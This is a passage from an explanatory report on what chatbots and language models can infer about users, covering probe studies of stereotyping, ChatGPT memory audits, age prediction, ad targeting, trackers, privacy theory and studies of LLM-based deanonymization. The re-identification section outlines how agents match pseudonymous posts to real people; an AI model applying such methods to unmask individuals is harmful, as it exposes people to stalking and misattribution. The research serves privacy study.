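This account relies on the model's stated reasons, which may not be the real causes of its guesses. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) provides firmer evidence from a controlled experiment. The researchers built 14,000 artificial conversations from templates and gave them to three small models. In some, the user asked only about neutral things, such as bread, and in others about things stereotypically linked to a particular group, such as miso soup. The researchers then used a probe,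 a simple classifier trained on a model's internal state, to find out which group the model associated with the user. For Google's Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

Even when users gave their gender at the start, Llama still assigned them the wrong one in up to 38.6% of conversations about interests associated with another gender, according to the probe. Users would have trouble discovering such assumptions by asking, because when users who had not described themselves asked directly about their gender or race, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. But when asked for a story about a festival from the user's culture after stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

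Each stereotyped conversation contained six such items in a row, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary use, where people mix topics. The experiment still shows that topics alone can change how a model represents a user, which supports Zaman and Garimella's reading of the explanations.

### What the filter left in

The study's highest score is for country, which is also the hardest result to interpret. Writing in Portuguese is enough to suggest Brazil, even to a human reader. The filter's instructions also do not mention local currencies, schools or exams, so messages that clearly point to a country could remain.

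It is unclear whether the chats given to the model still contained place names. The paper's introduction and discussion describe software that removed named people, places and organisations, but its methods section states that this software only helped to count disclosures in English messages. According to Zaman and Hoque, an automated step had already replaced names and locations with generic placeholders when the donations arrived. The result for country is impressive if that step left few words like "Lagos" or "Karachi" in the chats. If many remained, the score partly measures Llama's ability to recognise a country from the places users named.

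Zaman and Garimella used one model as both filter and guesser, which they present as a safeguard because the guesser is then no more capable than the filter. But the filter judged messages one at a time, while the guesser could connect clues across months of messages. The two tasks also had different instructions. The filter might keep a question about pain while breastfeeding because it contains no phrase like "as a woman", yet the question makes the user's gender almost certain. Zaman and Garimella do not report how many self-descriptions the filter missed. The filter probably caught most plain statements of age, since the guesser placed all 59 of the oldest users in younger brackets, which would be unlikely if their messages had still included statements like "I am 52".

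Grammar can reveal gender too. In Portuguese, a tired man writes "cansado" and a tired woman "cansada", and many Hindi and Urdu verb forms also change with the speaker's gender. The filter did not check for such endings. The paper does not report gender accuracy by country or language, so the effect could be large or negligible.

It is also unclear how much text the filter removed. Its instructions concern demographic statements, which are rare, but the paper uses the same label for the 34.5% of messages with personal information, most of which are about work, habits, mood or location. If the filter removed all of those messages before Llama made its predictions, the scores are a conservative estimate of what redacted chats reveal, but if it removed only the demographic statements, the remaining text still contained plenty of personal detail.

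Llama 3.3 was far from the frontier in 2026, and the researchers ran it in a compressed form. Zaman and Hoque, who used the same model, describe it as comparable to the older GPT-4o and say they needed a model that could run offline on hardware limited to 70 billion parameters. In a trial on 100 cases per attribute, Zaman and Garimella found that accuracy rose with each increase in model size, from 68% with an 8-billion-parameter model to 83% with Llama 3.3 for country, and from 62% to 76% for gender. A current frontier model might well do better, although accuracy on Reddit comments did not keep rising with newer models. It is harder to predict whether a better model would rely less on stereotypes or apply them more consistently.

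The participants were also comfortable with technology and young, with more than three quarters under 35. Zaman and Garimella suggest this may have made them easier to profile than the general population. People with especially private chats may have declined to donate them, in which case the study would understate how much users disclose.

### Personality and values

Researchers have also used real chats to infer personality, which accounted for some of the weaker results from Likes. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people for *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026). They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three levels of each trait. It did better than random guessing "in multiple cases", which implies that it did not in others. For extraversion, accuracy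 on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline, or about 48% correct if the baseline was one in three.

The study's top accuracy was 61%, according to a Euronews article, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). Agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest traits to predict, conscientiousness was hard, and longer histories improved the predictions. Because 61% is the best result across several traits, typical accuracy must be lower. Like the regressions on Likes, these models needed labelled examples, so the study does not show what a general-purpose model could do from an instruction alone.

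Zero-shot results depend on how the conversation comes about. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot talked with people and then estimated their traits. When it was told to draw out relevant information, its estimates correlated with people's test scores at 0.44 on average, about the same as the best personality result from Likes. Models did worse when they could not steer the conversation. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on 555 interviews in which people described recent emotional and social experiences. The models had limited ability to match the participants' own questionnaire answers.

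In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied 20 people who texted a chatbot for a month, averaging 159 exchanges each. A model then predicted their answers to a 57-question survey of personal values. The predictions agreed moderately with the real answers, but the model overestimated how much people valued independence of thought and action and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, so feeling understood is a poor guide to a model's accuracy.

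### Ethnicity, relationship status and occupation

Zaman and Garimella did not try to infer any of the three attributes that people most often say phone data can reveal. They asked the Indian participants about caste but left it out of the experiment because they feared that showing it could be inferred might legitimise automated caste profiling.

The closest evidence on ethnicity and relationship status comes from single conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, a set of 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries who reported their own attributes. They prompted Kimi K2.6, a much newer model than Llama 3.3, to guess seven attributes from each conversation, and got answers for 7,481 conversations. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when every question has one answer.

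| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% |

For ethnicity and marital status, Kimi did slightly worse than always guessing the most common answer. The conversations did contain some demographic information. For example, Black participants talked about religion more often than others, and white participants talked less about managing relationships. But these tendencies were too weak for Kimi to classify individuals reliably from one conversation.

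This test is harder than one that uses a full chat history. The gain over always guessing the most common answer was about nine points for gender, close to the ten points in Zaman and Garimella's study, but there was no gain for age, compared with 12 points from full histories. Months of messages might likewise reveal a marriage or an ethnic background that one conversation does not. PRISM also differs from everyday use because 61% of the conversations came from participants the organisers had asked to discuss their values or something controversial. The researchers turned off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs.

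Models appear to infer personal attributes much more accurately from synthetic chats. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model read 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it tried to infer, and more than 90% of the time for marital status. These figures count only the attributes it tried to infer, which were 43% of those possible. Synthetic users may also mention facts that real people would leave out. An occupation came up in 45% of the synthetic conversations but in 26% of those in HOPE, an existing collection of counselling conversations.

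None of these studies tested whether a model can infer an occupation from real chats. PRISM records whether participants had a job, but Neplenbroek and colleagues did not include this among the seven attributes. A chatbot may seldom have to infer occupation, since Zaman and Garimella counted about 108,000 messages in which people disclosed something about their work or education.

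## What do chatbot services infer and keep about their users?

Experiments with donated chats show what someone could infer about a person from their chat history. Chatbot companies hold such histories for all their users, but that does not mean they try to infer users' religion or income. Company documents and independent audits show that chatbot services store much of what users tell them and reuse it in later conversations. There is less evidence about how often they infer something a user never said, or what they pass to other companies. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT.

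### How chatbot memory works

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Chatbot memory consists of notes about a user that a service stores and later adds to the model's input. In the version OpenAI launched in April 2024, ChatGPT could call an internal tool named "bio" during a conversation. If a user mentioned learning Python for a new job, the model might send the note "User is learning Python" to the tool, which saved it to a list. In later conversations, the service could include the saved notes in the model's input alongside the user's new message.

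*What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella, 2026) gives three reasons why these notes deserve attention even though OpenAI already has the chats. The list of notes is far shorter than the chat history, so a stranger could use it to get a quick picture of someone's life. A detail from a request for dinner ideas can affect a later answer about work or money. A note can also remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

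In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that draws on many past chats to produce a description of the user. At first this supplemented the saved notes, but the version announced in June 2026 in OpenAI's *Dreaming* replaced them as the main system, starting with paying subscribers in the United States. This version also updates stored information over time, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for takeaway food without naming a place, and ChatGPT suggests restaurants near the user's home.

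ChatGPT has become better at using facts from earlier chats. On OpenAI's own test of factual recall, the 2024 system succeeded 41.5% of the time, the 2025 system 67.9% and the 2026 system 82.8%, according to an article on Glasp. The test does not measure how often ChatGPT is right about things the user never said.

ChatGPT's memory can now draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as chats, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read a summary of what the system has stored, but OpenAI warns that the summary leaves things out.

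The change makes inference more likely because the background process can connect clues from months of chats, as the model did in the study of donated histories, whereas a saved note usually came from one message or conversation. Nobody has yet published an audit showing whether the resulting accounts contain facts that users never stated. All the audits so far examined the older saved notes, and Zaman and Hoque report that the data ChatGPT users can export no longer seems to include memory entries.

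### What the saved notes contained

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their right under EU data protection law to obtain their records. The records of 65 users contained saved notes, 2,050 in total. The researchers searched the message before each note for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found them in only 84 cases. The model had apparently written the other 96% without being asked.

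Two audits of a separate set of donated histories agree that nearly all notes were saved automatically. They used the ChatGPT exports described in the previous section, in which 766 people had saved notes. Zaman and Hoque searched for similar phrases in several languages, allowing for typing errors, and classified 95.4% of the notes as automatic. Garimella had GPT-5 judge each note and got 99.4%. The difference probably comes from the methods, since a phrase search can mistake a casual "remember" for a command.

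OpenAI's help pages are inconsistent about what ChatGPT saves as memories. *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* defines saved memories as details users have "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". According to the page on memory, ChatGPT may also save context it considers useful, which is much closer to what the audits found.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the contents of the notes. They found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of the notes, and special category data, which EU law protects most strictly, in 7%. Health data was the most common special category. The 28% is a rough figure, because human annotators agreed with the model only 74% of the time on average. It may also be too low under EU law, because the legal definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and every note belongs to somebody's account.

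GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the notes, though most of it was probably less intrusive than that sounds. The category covers desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs and several other mental states. Of the notes in it, 73% recorded a desire, which included any preference or goal, and only 14% recorded an emotion (about 7% of all notes). Still, some notes were intimate, such as one about a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family.

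### Do the notes record or infer?

The researchers calculated what share of each note's words appeared in the user's current conversation or in earlier notes, and the average was 84%. The study's abstract describes this result as 84% of the notes being "directly grounded in user context", but a note can share most of its words with a conversation and still misstate what the user meant. Including earlier notes also raises the figure, because ChatGPT wrote those itself. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that triggered it, the average fell to 47%.

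In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o compared each note with the same material and rated how well the material supported it. It judged that 77% of the notes repeated or paraphrased what the user had said, 14% could be logically inferred from it, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. The researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with nearly all of them.

The published examples of inference are modest. One user asked for cheap meals that would provide more energy, and ChatGPT saved a note that the user wanted to improve their energy levels through diet. Another asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is likely but not certain. Some notes rated as unsupported may have been correct, because they were based on uploaded files that the judging model could not access. Dash and colleagues did not count the notes in which ChatGPT inferred a sensitive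 attribute, such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, that the user had not mentioned.

### Mostly mundane

Garimella's analysis covers the most notes, 12,112. About 65% of them contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Names appeared in 14.6%, employment or other economic details in 5.8%, locations in 4.2% and family details in 3.7%.

Only 84 notes (0.7%) were in the most sensitive group, which included addiction, domestic violence, immigration status and mental-health crises. But they belonged to 46 people, or 6% of the users with notes. One note listed six psychiatric drugs, most with doses. Two others contained working credentials, including the username and password for a student's database. These users had probably typed the details to get help with an immediate problem.

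Garimella found that 703 notes contained identifying information about someone other than the user, such as a child's name and age or a spouse's employer. More than a quarter of the users had at least one such note. The person described would usually have no way of knowing that the note existed.

Ordinary notes can also identify someone when combined. A city, an employer and a job title might each fit thousands of people, but perhaps only one person fits all three. Among the 577 users with at least three notes, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk. Garimella did not test these ratings by trying to identify anyone. The whole analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10 in computing. Garimella warns that the results need more checking.

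The audits differ mainly in what they count as sensitive. Dash's 7% includes any mention of health, religion or another protected subject, while Garimella's 0.7% covers only the most serious details. A person with dozens of notes has a fair chance of having at least one that mentions a protected subject, as 54% of Dash's participants did.

### Health information in chats and notes

Zaman and Hoque found health information in 21.3% of 179,057 conversations, but much of it was not about illness. In about two thirds of these conversations, users either gave personal details such as age and sex as background to a health or fitness question, or described habits such as diet and exercise. Symptoms accounted for 16%. The researchers rated 3.6% of all conversations as high or extreme risk, usually because the user named a clinic or doctor, or disclosed a stigmatized condition such as addiction or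 HIV. Like Zaman and Garimella's count of disclosures, these figures may be too high because Llama 3.3 had similar instructions to treat symptoms as the user's own.

The researchers then classified the saved notes, apparently combining those from the same conversation, which gave them 7,051 records. They report health disclosures in 41% of these, but their own risk scores suggest 18%. Llama gave the other 82% the lowest score, which it was told to use only for text with no personal health data. Most of the supposed disclosures were demographic details, such as age or occupation, which can appear in a note that has nothing to do with health.

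Zaman and Hoque found that 3.6% of memory records had a high or extreme score, the same share as for conversations, which does not support their claim that memory keeps a disproportionate amount of high-risk information. Symptoms were the main subject of about 3.4% of conversations and 1.8% of memory records, so the records seem to have left out many symptoms.

Their stronger point is that a chatbot's notes can go out of date. Someone who asks about a cough expects it to pass, but the note may read "User experiences a persistent dry cough", with no date or sign that the cough has ended. The chatbot could later treat a week's illness as a chronic condition. The paper gives examples, in which the researchers replaced identifying details, but does not count how often this happened. OpenAI's newer system updates travel plans once a trip is over and might correct notes about illness too, but a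 cough has no set end date, and people seldom go back to a chatbot to report that it has cleared up.

### Estimating who is under 18

Age is the clearest case of an attribute that OpenAI sets out to infer. In January 2026 the company announced a model, described in *Our approach to age prediction*, that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Its inputs include the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day when the user is active. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, updated in November, also lists the general topics a user talks about. The estimate can override a date of birth the user has given.

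Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users it estimates to be under 18 in a version called ChatGPT for Teens, which limits some features and kinds of content. This is meant to protect minors, including those who lie about their age, but a wrong estimate can restrict an adult or leave a child without the protections.

None of these documents gives an accuracy figure for age prediction. The help page says only that it "is not perfect". TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults the system had classed as teenagers, but complaints don't show how common the error is. In the donated chats, a language model correctly placed only about half of users among four adult age brackets. However, identifying minors is a different task, and OpenAI has more signals.

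The base-rate problem arises here too, because most users are adults. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 accounts belong to minors, and the model flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. It would flag 900 minors and 450 adults, so one in three flagged accounts would belong to an adult.

An adult who wants to correct OpenAI's age estimate has to supply more personal data. Persona, an outside company, checks a live selfie, an identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running the prediction on that account.

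### Choosing advertisements from conversations

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, and shows them only to adults on its Free and Go plans. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of someone who asks for help choosing a mattress and sees an ad beside the answer. Picking that ad requires no profile of the user, because the conversation already shows what they want to buy.

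When personalization is on, ChatGPT can choose ads using past chats, memory and the ads a person has hidden or clicked, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026. It also keeps a list of topics for choosing ads, which the user can view and delete. This list is a profile of inferred interests, even if each topic comes from something the user explicitly asked about. OpenAI does not report how accurate the topics are. It is not initially offering personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

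Advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe conversations where their product may be relevant, according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers. OpenAI matches ads to conversations itself and says it gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, without chats, memories, names or email addresses. However, when someone clicks on an ad, the advertiser can usually tell which ad brought them to its website. If the advertiser aimed that ad at conversations about moving house, it can guess that the visitor is moving. The guess is uncertain because OpenAI treats the hints as loose guidance.

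OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) rule out ads in conversations about sensitive health conditions, grief, loneliness, serious debt and several other personal difficulties. To apply this protection, the company's systems have to detect whether a user is disclosing such a problem. The policies cover where an ad may appear, but the help page does not say whether a sensitive chat can influence the ads a user sees in later conversations about other topics.

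### What users can turn off

OpenAI offers many controls, but several do less than their names suggest. The table summarizes its help pages from October and November 2026.

| Action | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off Memory | ChatGPT stops using memory to personalize answers | Past chats, which it may use if the user turns Memory on again |
| Select "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often | The source of the information |
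| Delete a chat | Removes that chat | Any saved note made from it |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and any saved notes |
| Use a temporary chat | Creates no memories and shows no ads | Existing memories may still affect the answers unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" |
| Turn off personalized ads | OpenAI stops using other chats and ad history to choose ads | Ads based on the current chat |
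| Verify age | OpenAI stops estimating the user's age | The date of birth or age estimate from Persona |

To remove a fact completely from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete the saved note, every chat that mentions the fact and any file that contains it, and disconnect any apps that hold it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days. It may also make limited use of personal context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when Memory is off.

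### What outside trackers received

A chatbot website can also send information to other companies through trackers, small programs that sites embed to measure visits and advertising results. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot services in May 2026, counting iAsk twice because it has a separate companion mode. They created accounts, accepted all cookies, typed prepared questions and recorded what each site sent to outside trackers.

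| What trackers received | General chatbots (25) | Education, health and legal chatbots (17) | Total (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation title | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| The user's exact prompt | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Conversation content and the user's email, both to one company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

The cause is usually that chatbot sites use trackers designed for older kinds of website. Trackers routinely record the title of the page a person is viewing, which on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes". Many chatbots give each conversation its own page, with a title that summarizes the user's question. When the user opens the conversation, the tracker records that title and sends it off. On You.com, the web address contained the prompt itself. Microsoft's Clarity, a tool that lets site owners replay visits, could read the text on the page, including what the user had typed.

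Recipients can learn something sensitive from such data without inferring anything. Health chatbots passed on a test prompt that began "I've been feeling really anxious", and legal chatbots passed on prompts about immigration status. On eight of the 15 services in the last row, the researchers saw the email address and the conversation arrive together or with a shared identifier. On the other seven, the recipient would have to match them some other way, such as by IP address. Some sites converted the email address into a fixed code before sending it, but a company that already has the address can compute the same code and recognize the person.

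ChatGPT was among the 21 services. Its site sent conversation titles to Meta and the user's email to Google, so neither company received both. OpenAI has since removed those trackers, as has the company behind Grok. The trackers were separate from the ads inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers. Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot were not among the 21, but the study did not count data that stayed within one company, such as anything Gemini sent to Google's own trackers.

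Bekos and colleagues tested only websites, from one location in the United States, so results might differ for mobile apps or for visitors who refuse cookies. The study recorded what trackers received. It did not examine whether Google, Meta or anyone else used the data to build profiles. The researchers regard the collection as inadvertent. Several services had privacy notices promising not to share user data for targeted advertising. After the researchers reported the problem, TheLawGPT fixed it by changing the settings of one tracker.

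## What harm does a right or a wrong inference do?

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for dinner recipes without soft cheese or raw fish, then for something to settle her stomach in the mornings, and the chatbot infers that she is pregnant. She has told nobody, and nobody has stolen or leaked anything. Philosophers of privacy disagree about whether anyone has wronged her yet.

### Control and contextual integrity

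One long-standing account defines privacy as control. The philosopher Charles Fried, quoted in Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, called it "the control we have over information about ourselves". The woman chose to disclose her recipe questions but not her pregnancy, so on this account she loses some of that control as soon as the chatbot infers the pregnancy. That explains why she might feel exposed before anything else has happened. But a grocer who notices what she has stopped buying takes away the same control, and few people would say that the grocer wronged her by noticing.

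Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating a right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys are failing, which Smith did not realize he was revealing. Mainz thinks Tom did nothing wrong, since he obtained each piece of information legitimately and only reasoned from it. If the inference itself were a violation, merely having a thought could violate someone's rights.

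This defence has limits, some of which Mainz accepts. It does not cover information obtained by deception, so it would not excuse a chatbot that steers the conversation to learn a user's secrets. He also grants that companies may have acquired much of their data illegitimately. The argument about thoughts applies better to a doctor than to a chatbot service, which may store its conclusion in a note that it can reuse or pass on.

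Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), concentrates on where information goes. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she describes privacy as the appropriate flow of information and says each social setting has its own norms for it. These norms cover whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what conditions it moves. If a doctor tells a patient's employer about symptoms the patient described in confidence, the recipient and the conditions change, and the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

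On this account, the chatbot may do nothing wrong by leaving raw fish out of the next recipe, because that serves the purpose the woman wrote to it for. Using the inference that she is pregnant to choose advertisements is much harder to justify, and selling it to an employer would be a clear breach. The control account classes all three as a loss of control and is less useful for telling them apart.

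Inference also creates a problem for contextual integrity, because it changes the type of information. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original data are enough for what someone infers from it. Few people mind who sees a recipe question, so if the same norms applied to a pregnancy inferred from it, almost anyone could be told. She finds raw signals such as mouse clicks and bare coordinates even harder, since they appear to have no meaning for a norm to apply to. Chatbots are also difficult because people bring recipes, symptoms and legal troubles to the same service, and it isn't obvious whether the norms of a cookbook or a clinic should apply. Even so, contextual integrity gives the more useful answer here, since most of the harm depends on who learns of the pregnancy and what they do next.

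### Who acts on an inference

| Route to harm | Who acts | What they infer | What they decide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A publication, relative or colleague | Sexual orientation, pregnancy | To tell others | Documented |
| Discrimination | An employer, landlord or lender | Ethnicity, health | To withhold an offer | Documented tools, but individual losses are hard to trace |
| Manipulation | An advertiser or political campaign | Personality, a weakness | Which message to send | Experiments with disputed results |
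| Stalking | A former partner or a stranger | Home, workplace, routine | Where to find the person | Documented with bought data, conjecture for language models |
| State surveillance | Police or security services | Religion, dissent | Whom to question or detain | Documented with simpler software |
| Re-identification | Anyone with a suitable model and web access | The name behind an account | To attach everything in it to that person | Experiments and a few real cases |

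Harm often begins with re-identification. Once someone knows who wrote a set of anonymous posts, they can use whatever the posts reveal about health or politics against the writer.

The clearest case of exposure is that of a priest who resigned as general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops in July 2021. The Pillar, a Catholic news site, had obtained commercially available app data that contained no names. It found a device that regularly appeared at the priest's home, his office and family addresses, and reported that Grindr, a gay dating app, had been used on it. Linking the device to the priest took some inference, but the use of Grindr came close to disclosing his sexual orientation. The case shows that this kind of exposure happens, but not that a statistical guess from something as bland as musical taste has ruined anyone.

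Facebook Likes fed into a tool that advertisers could use to discriminate. In *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, ProPublica (2016) reported buying a housing advertisement that excluded people with African American, Asian American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook assigned these labels from users' activity, including the pages they liked, and said that they described interests and not race. The purchase showed that a landlord could exclude people by inferred ethnicity, but it did not identify anyone who missed out on a home. People excluded this way would rarely know, because they would not see the advertisement.

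Human Rights Watch (2019), in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, examined an app that police used in Xinjiang, where most residents belong to Muslim minorities. The system behind the app flagged people to officials for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. These crude rules were dangerous because of the power of the police who acted on them.

Stalkers have found victims without having to infer where they were. In 1999, a man bought a young New Hampshire woman's workplace address from an online information broker, then went there and killed her. No comparable case shows a stalker using a language model to infer where someone lives, though the accuracy of the models' location guesses makes this plausible.

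### Does targeting by personality persuade?

The best-known evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017) by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues. Two of its authors also worked on the original study of Likes. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected audiences by Likes associated with extraversion or introversion. In one experiment, they showed women beauty advertisements written for either extraverts or introverts. Advertisements that matched the audience produced about 50% more purchases than mismatched ones, but there were only 390 purchases among the roughly 3.1 million people reached.

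In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that the comparison was not a randomized experiment. Facebook's system selected which members of each audience saw each advertisement, favouring people likely to respond. The matched and mismatched groups may therefore have differed in ways unrelated to personality.

Randomized tests with language models have given mixed results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts gave 8,587 people political messages from GPT-4. Messages tailored to the reader's characteristics were persuasive, but no more so than generic ones. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or the model. GPT-4 was more persuasive than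 human debaters when it had a few personal facts about its opponent, but had no clear advantage without them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested nearly 77,000 people and found that personalization added little to persuasiveness compared with how developers trained and prompted the model.

These three studies mainly used facts that participants had supplied, and using inferred traits instead would add errors. On balance, tailoring a message to someone's personality seems to have a small and unreliable effect, though a small effect may still be useful to a campaign that reaches millions. The studies also provide little evidence about a more worrying possibility, that someone could use an inferred weakness, such as debt or loneliness, to choose whom to exploit and when.

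### How weak guesses single out a person

A guess that fits thousands of people can still help to identify one of them. Imagine an anonymous forum user in a city of 500,000 adults, and a model that guesses five things about the writer:

| Guess | Share of adults who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 250,000 |
| In her thirties | 1 in 5 | 50,000 |
| Nurse | 1 in 50 | 1,000 |
| Cycles to work | 1 in 10 | 100 |
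| Has twins | 1 in 50 | 2 |

The arithmetic assumes that the attributes are independent, but most nurses are women, so the first guess adds little to the third and the true number is nearer four. A more serious problem is that the guesses may be wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). In the other two thirds of cases, the shortlist leaves out the writer, and anyone on it is the wrong person. A careful investigator would therefore treat each guess as making some candidates more likely, and would look for confirmation before settling on a name.

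Language models can now do much of the work of re-identifying people in anonymous data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues repeated a famous attack on film ratings released by Netflix. They gave models 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few ratings from one of those users, with some scores and dates altered. Given two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right history 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the method designed for the original attack and 53% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5.

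In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts. All of the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each person's posts, the researchers' software removed names and links, and an agent searched the web for the person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. The researchers warn that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since their owners had not tried to hide.

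They also ran the search in reverse, as a stalker might, starting from 987 known people and looking for their accounts among about 89,000. At a threshold where 99% of the matches were correct, the system found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method.

Every one of those 987 people had an account to find. Someone searching for a real person's secret account doesn't know whether it exists, and that uncertainty lowers precision:

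precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)W)

Here π is the share of the people sought who have an account in the pool. The system matches a share T of those people to the right account and a share F to the wrong one. It also wrongly matches a share W of the people who have no account. If T is 45% and F and W are each 0.5%, precision, the share of matches that are right, is 99% when everyone sought has an account and 47% when only one in 100 does.

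Lermen and colleagues report that a related attack on Reddit histories could still find 9% of the users who had a match, at 90% precision, when only one person in 10,000 had one. That would require a false-match rate (W) of about one in a million among people without a match. The test included only 5,000 such people, far too few to establish a rate that low even if none of them was falsely matched.

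Success is much rarer when researchers start from real data and do not select people who are easy to find. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined 1,250 redacted interviews about using AI at work and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. On 822 synthetic interviews built from real people's public web pages, the best models named the person in 47% to 48% of cases. The synthetic result shows what a model can do when the web contains the answer. The 3.4% rate is a better guide to how often that happens, though the researchers had no list of the interviewees' names to check against.

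The lowest re-identification rate comes from Google searches. The EU requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymized search data with competitors. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, looked in a sample for searches by 98,501 people who had attended events such as conferences and races. Google confirmed matches for 0.094%, or about 93 people. Each match took three hours and cost €105, which the researchers consider too cheap to deter an attacker. They judged the overall risk insignificant given the contractual and technical controls on recipients. The test measured only whether they could find a person's record, not what someone could infer from the searches.

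Chat logs can be linked too. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, with names and other explicit identifiers masked. The agent correctly named one member by combining affiliation, research topic and dated events. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether a provider could recognize the same author across anonymous conversations. A provider could link at least one conversation for about 10% of users in a general collection and for 50% to 75% in a collection of programming chats. The false acceptance rate was 10%, which is high for acting on a single match. Still, if one linked conversation contains the author's name, the rest are no longer anonymous.

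### When the guess is wrong

If the woman with the recipe questions is cooking for a pregnant sister, the chatbot's guess that she is pregnant is wrong and reveals no secret. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone violates their privacy. The control account also has difficulty calling the guess a privacy violation, since she has no pregnancy to keep to herself. But an employer who believes the guess may pass her over for promotion, just as if she were pregnant.

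A wrong inference can be harder to guard against than a right one. People with a secret may know what to avoid mentioning, but someone who isn't pregnant has no reason to be careful about recipes. She can correct the mistake only if she learns of it, and doing so may require disclosing private facts. Such errors also affect some groups more than others, as the donated ChatGPT histories showed for women and older users.

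Re-identification can attribute one person's words to someone else. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in a model's search results but the model settled on a different answer, it named a specific innocent person 82% of the time. For the six strongest models with web access, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right. Among the names in which a model expressed high confidence, 89% to 97% were right. An employer or a police force could consider only high-confidence names, but an angry stranger looking for someone to blame may not.

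### What users accept

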